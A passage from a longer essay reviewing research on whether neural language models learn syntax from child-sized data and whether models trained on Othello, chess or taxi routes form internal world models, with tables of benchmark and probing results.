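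These designs make it easier to tell whether a model uses syntax trees, since the tree is part of the computation and doesn't have to be found with a probe. But a model forced to build trees can still build poor ones. A guaranteed hierarchy also provides less structure than the critics' innate grammar, because it doesn't specify which words belong together.

ELMo and BERT had no such guarantee. Their designers supplied a way for information to travel between words, an objective that rewards good predictions, and a very large amount of text by people who already had a grammar, but no trees in the architecture, the objective or the labels. The probe still recovers most of the links, which is evidence against the strong engineering version of the innateness claim, that a network will not learn syntax unless its designer builds it in. This result does not count against the weaker versions, because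 every one of these networks has some inductive bias, and even the random recurrent layer yielded more correct links than a chain of neighbouring words.

*Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) bears more directly on Chomsky's argument, because it tests whether BERT prefers a generalisation based on sentence structure or one based on word order when its evidence fits both. BERT preferred structure in three of four grammatical domains, including question formation, but preferred word order in the fourth, which concerns words like "any" and "ever". The paper presents this as tentative evidence that learners can acquire some linguistic universals without innate biases, but notes that BERT learned from far more language than any child hears.

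## Grammar learned from the amount of text a child hears

According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020), BERT was trained on about 4 billion words, and within a year other developers were using well over 100 billion. A child hears at most about 10 million words a year. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns what a learner can work out from the amount of language a child hears, so a fair test needs networks trained on a similar amount.

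### The argument, premise by premise

English forms a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" Some statements have two auxiliaries, such as "The man who did read the book will leave." This becomes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and not "Did the man who read the book will leave?"

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in five steps. The steps below are applied to questions.

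1. The child has to find the right rule among many candidates. One candidate is "move the auxiliary of the main clause", which depends on how the words group into clauses. Another is "move the first auxiliary", which depends only on word order.
2. The speech the child hears does not settle the matter. Most questions fit both rules. The decisive ones have a relative clause attached to the subject, and by one count they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences that adults address to children.
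3. Children arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could pick out that rule from such evidence.
5. Therefore children must have biases specific to language.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks. A corpus of 10 million words of mostly spoken English has about 1.4 million sentences, so even if only 0.1% of them were decisive questions, there would be 1,400. Children may also learn indirectly, from other constructions that suggest English rules operate on phrases. Step 3 holds better for older children. In a 1987 study by Crain and Nakayama, children under about four and a half formed 38% of such questions correctly, while older children up to age six formed 80% correctly.

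The largest jump in the argument is from step 4 to step 5. Every learner needs some inductive bias, but this supports only the minimal nativism that Ramsey and Stich thought no network could threaten. The disputed claim is that the bias must be specific to language.

### Why a trillion words do not answer it

GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI, picks the right question in 96.8 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the type of relative clause. This is not evidence against step 2. If only one sentence in ten thousand were decisive, a trillion words of text, at twenty words per sentence, would still contain five million decisive sentences. A child hearing 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear that much text. A model trained on that much shows that the rule can be learned from text, but Chomsky's argument is about a much smaller sample.

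A language model also learns from a different kind of experience than a child does. Linzen and Baroni compare the model to someone who learns a language by reading whole libraries alone in a dark room. Children get far fewer words, but they can see what people are talking about, and people answer them. Sight can't be essential, though, since blind children learn to talk.

Small controlled experiments avoid the problem of how much text a network sees, but the early ones gave unstable results. Linzen and Baroni describe one by McCoy and colleagues, who trained networks to turn statements into questions but withheld the questions that would show whether to move the main auxiliary or the first one. Some networks correctly moved the main auxiliary. Small changes, even a different set of random initial weights, could reverse the outcome, and the architectures that got questions right still followed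 word order in a similar test of agreement. Only networks built around trees learned the structural rule reliably, and only when the designers supplied correct trees for both the statement and the question.

### POSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench to test the argument on more than one construction. The benchmark covers four phenomena that linguists use in such arguments, divided into nine subcategories with 500 sentence pairs each.

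| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot move out of) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding (what a reflexive can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
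| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Estimates of how much language children hear by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million words. Yang and colleagues therefore trained models on sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, and added a set of 100 million to represent early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets is transcribed speech, and the rest is simple writing. One source, a collection of short stories written by an AI system, supplies a million of the smallest set's 10 million words. This slightly weakens the design, because that system was not limited to a child's input.

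In one condition they removed the direct evidence, meaning the sentences that favour the right rule over its rival. Such sentences are identifiable only for question formation and binding. The filter was deliberately broad and matched 0.22% of sentences for question formation and 0.067% for binding.

The learners were transformers of the GPT-2 design, LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain) and 5-gram models, which predict each word from counts of what followed the previous four. A model passes a pair if the acceptable sentence has the lower perplexity, the exponential of the average loss over its $n$ words:

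$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

The table shows the percentage of pairs passed, where guessing would give 50%. Direct evidence was removed from all sets except those of 100 million words. The neural scores are averages over three training runs.

| Learner and words of text | Islands | Questions | Binding | *Wanna* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 10 million | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
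| Transformer, 30 million | 72.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Transformer, 50 million | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Transformer, 100 million | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| LSTM, 10 million | 74.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| LSTM, 30 million | 79.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 78.1 |
| LSTM, 50 million | 82.9 | 45.8 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| LSTM, 100 million | 82.8 | 45.1 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| 5-gram, 10 million | 58.3 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 77.4 |
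| 5-gram, 30 million | 60.8 | 56.8 | 43.1 | 79.6 |
| 5-gram, 50 million | 61.4 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 74.6 |
| 5-gram, 100 million | 63.9 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 73.6 |

Transformers trained on 10 million words with no direct evidence score significantly above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, and that innate syntax is not the only possible way to arrive at these generalisations.

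The 5-gram scores make this hard to accept for question formation. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, so it can't represent a main clause. Yet with 10 million words of training text, it did better than the transformer on questions and about as well on *wanna*. A model can evidently reach these scores without the structural rule. The transformer's score on questions also falls as its training text grows, and at 100 million words it no longer differs significantly from chance. So there is little sign that these networks learned the rule for forming questions, the example that Chomsky's argument made famous.

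The transformer's results look better on binding, where its accuracy rises to 73.1% while the 5-gram models stay below chance. That figure averages two kinds of pairs. At 100 million words, the transformer passes 91.1% of the pairs like the one about the boy and the girl, but only 55.1% of those with a further noun inside the subject of the reflexive's own clause, as in "the woman said that the man who hugged the girl saw himself". A learner that matched every reflexive to the nearest noun before it would do well on the simpler pairs. Judging by the templates that generated the harder pairs, it would get about half of those right, which is close to the transformer's result.

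Islands are the best case for the networks. Both neural designs beat the 5-gram models at every size, and with 50 million words the transformer passed 91.3% of the pairs with sentences like "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" But it failed on complex noun phrases, one subcategory of islands, where it passed only 41.6% of the pairs.

Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect. After training on 10 million words, the transformer scored 55.0% on questions when the training text included the decisive sentences and 55.7% when it didn't. Both scores are near chance, so it is simpler to suppose that the model didn't learn the rule in either condition than that indirect evidence was enough.

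Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) give a more convincing case of learning from indirect evidence in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. They trained models on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia text after breaking up every noun phrase with more than one modifier, so the models never saw phrases like "two fluffy dogs". The models still gave the normal order a higher probability than reversed orders like "fluffy two dogs" in 70 to 76% of test pairs. How strongly each type of modifier tends to occur with particular nouns did not explain this preference. The models' preferences differed somewhat from people's. The models were most consistent in ordering a demonstrative and a numeral ("these two"), whereas people in comparable experiments are most consistent in ordering a demonstrative and an adjective ("these fluffy").

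### Slower than children

Yang and colleagues' other main finding is that the networks need more data than children do. They took the children's scores from earlier studies of language development. The transformer's scores are again those without direct evidence.

| Percentage correct | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
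| Adjunct islands ("after seeing Jack") | 67 (age 3) | 78 (age 4) | 73.5 | 91.3 |
| Complex noun phrase islands | 55.3 (3–4) | 92.5 (4–5) | 37.4 | 41.6 |
| Question formation | 38 (3–4½) | 80 (4½–6) | 55.7 | 53.8 |
| Binding | 57.5 (4–4½) | 89.4 (6–6½) | 52.8 | 65.1 |

The children produced sentences, acted them out with toys, or did similar tasks, so their scores have no 50% baseline and can't be compared directly with the network's. The trends are still informative. On three of the four tests, children improve by more than 30 points within about two years, while a network given five times as much text gains at most 12. On adjunct islands, the network improves about as much as the children do, and perhaps more.

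Yang and colleagues then tested whether a suitable bias would close the gap. They trained small transformers on the 10-million-word set with three additions, each built in at a different place.

The weakest went into the initial weights. Before seeing any English, the model spent 2,000 steps on a formal language of matched brackets, which gave it some practice with nesting. A stronger bias entered through the training data and the objective: an automatic parser analysed every sentence, and training pushed the model's attention towards words that were close in the parse. The third addition changed the architecture's attention step to imitate a young child's short working memory. It subtracts a penalty that grows with distance and fades with practice,

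$$\text{softmax}\!\left(q_i K^\top + r^{t} b_i\right), \qquad b_i = [-(i-1), \dots, -1, 0]$$

where $K$ contains the keys, $t$ counts passes through the training text and $r$ is 0.6. For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 6 at $t=1$ and only 0.06 at $t=10$.

On three general tests of grammar, the parse-guided model did best and the model with the fading memory limit came second. On POSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller and depended on the phenomenon. Parse guidance helped with questions and binding, while bracket training combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

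General tests include many constructions that the training text illustrates well, and a bias towards nesting or nearby words can help a model learn those sooner. The poverty of the stimulus argument concerns cases where the text leaves the choice of rule open, and there a bias helps only if it favours the right rule. Knowing that sentences have tree structures doesn't tell a learner which phrases a question word can move out of. A nativist can therefore argue that the experiment tried the wrong biases, since Chomsky's proposals are much more specific than a general sensitivity to trees. But the result doesn't support those proposals either, because nobody has shown that a more specific bias would work. Yang and colleagues add that they tried only one implementation of each bias, and Linzen and Baroni had already warned that a failure to improve a network may reflect how hard it is to combine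 networks with symbolic knowledge.

### Languages no child could learn

In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors gave another reason to discount language models. They wrote in the *New York Times* that humans can learn only certain kinds of language, whereas programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". By their argument, a learner that resembles a child should find unnatural languages hard. They cited a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks handled agreement well even in partly reversed sentences.

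Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more widely in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, five times each. Some versions shuffled every sentence at random, some applied the same fixed shuffle to all sentences of a given length, and others shuffled words only within short windows. Other versions reversed all or part of each sentence, or marked a verb as singular or plural four words after the verb. English was the easiest to learn. The random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles, and the models learned number marking less well when it depended on counting words.

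Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hard languages were just random or more complex. They are clearly right about the random shuffles. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling them adds about 22 bits that no learner could predict, and a high perplexity is not evidence about GPT-2 specifically. Their objection to the fixed shuffles, that each sentence length amounts to a separate random language, is weaker. A fixed shuffle is reversible, so an ideal predictor would give the shuffled sentence exactly the probability of the original, and any difference in perplexity must come from the learner. GPT-2 therefore has a bias, though it could be a bias towards keeping related words close together, with no special role for phrases.

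Their better objection is that several impossible languages, including the partly reversed one, were almost as easy for GPT-2 to learn as English. A model of how children learn should not learn such languages so easily. GPT-2 had difficulty with a few other strange languages, but this shows little, because every learner must do badly on some data.

Work on more languages has given mixed results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on parallel texts in twelve languages, with about 10 million words in English. In every language except Italian, the natural version had lower perplexity than all its altered versions. But this did not hold across languages, since English shuffled in windows of three had lower perplexity than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic. A classifier that used perplexity to tell natural from impossible languages reached an F1 score of 0.75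 out of 1.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a similar method. It compared nine natural languages with six altered versions of each, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. The natural language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance ($p = 0.892$). Perplexity also varied far more between languages than between versions of the same language.

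The results for each alteration are more informative than the total. GPT-2 did worst on full reversal and on a swap of the first and third words. In each case, the natural version was easier to learn in only two languages. Full reversal keeps the words of each phrase together, and the swap leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so even a strongly biased learner might show little difference. Swapping neighbouring words throughout the sentence breaks up phrases, and with this alteration the natural version was easier in eight of nine languages. The count of 28 also gives tiny and large differences equal weight, although most of the learning curves nearly coincided.

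Ziv and colleagues concede that their different way of dividing text into tokens, their training settings and the size of their corpora could have changed their results, but add that a sound measure should not be so sensitive to these choices. This criticism is fair, but it applies to everyone who uses the measure. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports that models learn impossible languages less well than possible ones. The number of studies on each side keeps changing, but the dispute is not much closer to being settled.

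Researchers still need a pair of languages that are equally predictable, keep related words equally close, and differ only in whether a rule refers to phrases or to counted positions. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, cite a similar proposal by Tim Hunter. They no longer rely much on a single verdict about language models. Instead, they propose looking for differences between models and people and then changing the models, for example by limiting their nearly perfect memory for earlier words. This would require explicit hypotheses about which properties of models correspond to which properties of people.

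### Children and learners in general

The two lines of research address different questions. Step 5 of Chomsky's argument is that a learner *must* have linguistic biases. A single network that learned question formation from 10 million words without such biases would refute it, even if that network learned backwards English just as easily. Linzen and Baroni give the example of Merge, the operation by which, in Chomsky's theory, the mind combines phrases. A network that matched human syntax without a built-in restriction to Merge would show that the restriction isn't needed, but children could still have it, because there can be more than one way to learn the same thing.

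The impossible languages help test whether networks are good models of children. If GPT-2 learns partly reversed English easily and people can't, it is a poor model in that respect, but it could still be a counterexample to step 5. So far it is at best a partial one, since POSH-Bench offers some evidence for islands and almost none for questions. A network's failure wouldn't establish step 5 either, because a general-purpose learner with a better design, or one that could also see and talk to people, might succeed where a small transformer trained on transcripts did not.

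### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

Defenders of networks also argue that a child does not start from random weights, because evolution has shaped the human brain. On this view, a language model's initial training (pretraining) corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so it is unfair to compare the model's trillion words with a child's 50 million.

A defender who gives this reply concedes the innateness claim as it applies to children. If most of pretraining corresponds to evolution, then most of what it puts into the weights corresponds to innate endowment, and the child's own experience would not have been enough for a learner starting from nothing. The defender keeps only the engineering point that no designer had to work out the structure and write it in, and can add that a general search process produced it.

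The comparison between pretraining and evolution also fails in several ways. Pretraining on English teaches a model English, including its vocabulary and irregular verbs, whereas evolution left children able to learn any human language. The model learns by predicting sentences written by people who already have a grammar. For most of evolution there were no such sentences to learn from, and selection acted on survival and reproduction, not on predicting the next word. Gradient descent also sets the strength of every connection directly. The human genome can't list the strengths of the brain's trillions of connections, because it has only about three billion base pairs (roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each) and has to specify the whole body. Whatever it contributes to language must therefore be more compact instructions for growth and learning.

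A closer analogue would train a network in two separate phases. The first would use many languages, or something other than language, and the resulting weights would serve as the network's built-in structure. The second would train it on 10 to 50 million words of a language that was not in the first phase. The bracket training in POSH-Bench is a very small version of this, and on its own it did little to improve performance on the phenomena in question. Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths went further by using sampled tasks to give networks a grammatical prior, though Bowers and Mitchell maintain that this did not much reduce the amount of data the networks needed.

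## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

In a board game, the moves played so far determine the position exactly, and a short program can compute it, so a probe's output can be checked against a known answer. Syntax trees are less certain, because when a probe recovers only part of one, the linguists' tree may be wrong. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the game Othello and tested whether it learned to represent the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, became the standard example in the debate over whether language models contain world models, meaning internal representations of the state and rules of what the data describe.

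### A network that receives only moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

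Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and uses vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The input does not indicate that D3 is next to D4, or who made each move.

After training, the Othello network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not just memorised games, because when Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, its top prediction was still illegal in only 0.02% of cases on games it had never encountered. Another network, trained on only about 140,000 championship games, made illegal predictions in 5.17% of cases.

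They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers, in percent. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Non-linear (two layers) | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, whereas the non-linear probe recovered nearly the whole board. As with syntax, the probe may have computed the answer itself, a caution that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats for Othello-GPT. The first column is evidence against this, because even an untrained network passes on some information about which moves occurred. If the probe could have computed the position from that information, it would have done much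 better on the untrained network too.

### Flipping one disc

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues changed a single disc in its activations and checked whether its predictions changed accordingly.

In a one-move example, black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays E3, which turns the disc on E4 black. White has one disc left, on D5, and three legal replies: D3, F3 and F5. The researcher then edits the activations so that the probe reads E4 as white again. If E4 were white, F3 would no longer trap a black disc, but C4, E2 and E6 would become legal. The new set of legal moves is therefore C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5. The network could not have learned this answer from a real game, because the edited board has three black discs and two white ones, while a real board after one move always has four black and one white.

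The edit uses the same method as training, but it adjusts the activations and leaves all the weights alone:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at the latest move, $p(x)$ is the board that the probe predicts from it, $B'$ is the edited board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between $p(x)$ and $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later layer. After a single edit, later layers can restore the original disc from activations that the edit did not change.

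The edited board in the example has five legal moves, so the researcher takes the network's five most probable moves and counts as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. If the edit had no effect, the five would still include F3, which is illegal on the edited board, and would omit at least one legal move, for a total of at least two errors.

The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable by legal play, compared with 2.68 without the edits. For 1,000 edits that led to unreachable positions, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. This is better evidence than anyone has yet produced for syntax trees. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the network's predictions matched the new set of legal moves almost perfectly.

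### Why the first linear probes failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had failed to find the board because of how the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At one of the later layers, a linear probe for black, white and empty was 74.8% accurate, while one for mine, yours and empty was 99.6% accurate.

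A little algebra explains the difference. For a given disc, let $m$ be $+1$ if it is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours". Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only add up its inputs with fixed weights, so it can read $m$ or $t$ but not their product, which gives the colour. When black is to move, "mine" means black, and one move later it means white. A linear probe for colour can therefore tell full squares from empty ones but does little better than guess between black and white. About 53% of the squares are empty, so identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest at random would give about 76% accuracy, close to what the probe achieved.

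The non-linear probe had an extra layer that could do the multiplication needed to convert "mine" and "yours" into colours. The suspicion that the probe computed part of the board state itself was therefore partly right, but it did only this conversion, and the network had already computed who owned each disc.

Ownership is also more useful than colour for this task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent. A network that stored colours would need each rule twice, once for black and once for white.

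The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This edit produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it.

They concluded that researchers who choose what to probe for risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) spells out, a sceptic in 2022 could reasonably have taken the failure of linear probes as a sign that the network did not represent the board. A year later, linear probes succeeded on the same activations when they were used to test a slightly different question. A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a network lacks structure, in syntax as well as in board games. But researchers who are free to try many descriptions may also find one that fits by chance, which is another reason to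 insist on interventions.

### Many local rules

The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but they don't show how it computes that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that the model relies on many independent rules, each for a small part of the board.

Under one rule, if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct if the new disc has just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against another on D4. But the rule also applies in some cases where it is wrong, and later layers then have to correct the board.

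The network seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. A move in Othello is legal when a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns. The report identified 610 neurons that detect small groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corner squares rarely become playable early in a game. The report's evidence does not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

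Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rule-based neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. In the fifth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the probability of the move to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the move usually remained fairly probable without them, so something else must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention other circuits that track ownership from move to move and do not fit this kind of rule.

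Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are playable, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

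### Does a collection of local rules count as a world model?

Othello-GPT has a world model if a world model only has to represent the current state. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition however it computes the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also allows for a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour while cruder rules explain the rest. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical. Her *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025) concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models is still missing, and that networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello may owe their abilities to large "bags of heuristics".

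Readers of the 2024 report objected to the contrast between rules and an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look like unrelated rules too if a computer ran them all at once. Another noted that a transformer cannot feed a finished board back into its calculation for the next move. The obvious method updates the board one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

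These are good explanations of why the network works in parallel, but they don't address the critics' claim about variables. A programmer would write the trapping rule once and let a variable stand for the square. Othello-GPT seems to store many versions of the rule for different squares, each with its own weights, and nothing in its design guarantees that a rule learned in one corner will hold in another. This makes it more like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book than their grammar. The experiment without the C5 opening does not settle this, because the other openings still lead to games that fill the whole board. A better test would remove from the training data every game in which a certain pattern makes a certain corner playable, then check whether the network still handles that corner correctly.

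### Chess and the later tests

Work on chess began before Othello-GPT. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used a notation that writes each move as the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. One can therefore give a model a series of moves and the first square of the next move, then see whether it continues with a square that the piece there could reach. This lets researchers test whether the model keeps track of the pieces without having to look inside the model.

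*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines the internals of a model trained to predict real games one character at a time, with no built-in symbol for each move. Linear probes still found evidence that the model represented the board, and editing that representation affected its output. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict their moves. Adding a vector for high skill to its activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

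Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard as evidence that the Othello result holds across architectures and training methods. Yuan and Søgaard studied seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2, and found that the models represented the board in similar ways.

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on pairs of Othello-like games. The variants included one in which a move flips only the outermost trapped discs and another in which it removes trapped discs. Vectors for editing a network's internal board in one game worked almost as well in the other, so the networks had not learned two separate boards.

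Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two vocabularies looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating the whole space once at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure gave only 0.68 for random directions. The network had evidently learned the same arrangement from two unrelated sets of symbols, which is hard to explain if it had only learned associations between particular words.

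The chess results have held up less well. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, uses chess to argue that large language models fail to build and maintain adequate models of the world. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess models of their own, each with 86 million weights, against opponents that played only legal moves, chosen to provoke illegal replies. They call a model sound if no legal sequence of moves can make it reply illegally, and none of the 24 was sound.

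For a model that learned to predict moves from 10 million random games, the share of games with an illegal reply depended heavily on the opponent:

| How the opponent chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own favourite legal move | 17.2 |
| A random legal move | 67.3 |
| The move after which the probe misread the board most | 54.1 |
| The move after which the model gave an illegal reply the highest probability | 97.2 |

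Soundness is a demanding standard, because a single mistake fails a whole game. A model that makes illegal moves only 0.1% of the time would still fail in about 7% of games in which it has to move 75 times. But 97.2% is far more than occasional slips would produce, and low error rates on ordinary games evidently hide positions that the model handles badly. (Models that predict well but lack a coherent map also turn up outside board games.)

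The third opponent made the probe misread the board. If a model chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this opponent should cause more illegal moves than a random one, but it caused fewer. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board states found by probes have no causal role in predicting the next move.

This result contradicts the Othello result less directly than it seems to, because the probes read the last layer, where a model has nearly finished choosing its move. Othello-GPT forms its representation of the board in earlier layers and then uses it to choose a move, so a probe at the last layer might find only a leftover copy. Still, this result makes it unsafe to assume that a model uses its board representation just because a probe can read it.

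### What the designers and the games supplied

Li and colleagues wanted to provide "as few inductive biases as possible", and they avoided most of the ways a designer could build in a board. They used a standard GPT, set all its initial weights randomly, including the vectors for the 60 squares, and trained it only to predict the next move. No attached program checked the rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports signs of planning in a chess engine, but that engine, unlike the GPT, receives the board as input, square by square.

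The vocabulary did contain some structure, because each of the 60 playable squares had its own symbol. The network still had to learn how the squares relate to one another and what each one contains.

The training games supplied much more. A program that knew the board and the rules generated them, and they contained no mistakes. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability,

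$$p(\text{move}) = \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of legal moves, and zero to all the others. Strategy was irrelevant. The only way to improve was to work out which moves were legal, which depends on the whole board. Few kinds of data reward a hidden structure so directly. There was also a great deal of it: someone who played ten games a day would need almost 5,500 years to get through 20 million.

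Othello-GPT is the best evidence so far for the structure claim. The network was trained to predict moves, and it developed a representation of the board's squares and their contents that it demonstrably uses. It does not clearly support the claim about variables, since the rules that operate on the board appear to be local and repetitive.

Othello-GPT also weakens the claim that engineers need to build innate structure into neural networks. Marcus's 2018 list of things to build in included places and individuals that persist over time. Without having either built in, Othello-GPT learned a modest version of both, a board whose squares keep their contents until a move changes them. But Othello is a tiny world and the model trained on perfect records of it, so the result provides almost no evidence about what a child needs at birth.

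Building in a board could still be useful. The network trained on championship games had far less data and did much worse, although those games also differed in that the players were trying to win. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* found that access to the board during training improved performance when the dataset was small, which is where Manning had expected built-in structure to help. The benefit is less clear with plenty of data. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their models to report the board as well as predict moves, and after training on 10 million random games, the most effective opponent still provoked an illegal reply from them in 97.6% of games.

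## Orbits and street maps predicted without the expected structure

Othello-GPT had to track the whole board to predict legal moves so well. A network that predicts street directions can often give a legal turn without tracking the exact location, because many intersections allow the same turns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned the map.

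Researchers computed routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and then every move as a compass direction, such as "N" or "SW". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three gave a legal next direction almost every time. When the transformer trained on shortest routes generated whole routes between new pairs of points, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible.

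### Two tests for a hidden map

A model's ability to predict legal next turns is weak evidence that it has learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may allow the same moves for many turns before their legal moves differ, so a good test has to look further ahead than one move.

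The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. A network accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%. It fails the test if it accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after the other.

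The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let $M$ be the set that the network accepts after the first route but not after the second. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

is the share of real differences that the network recognises. Precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

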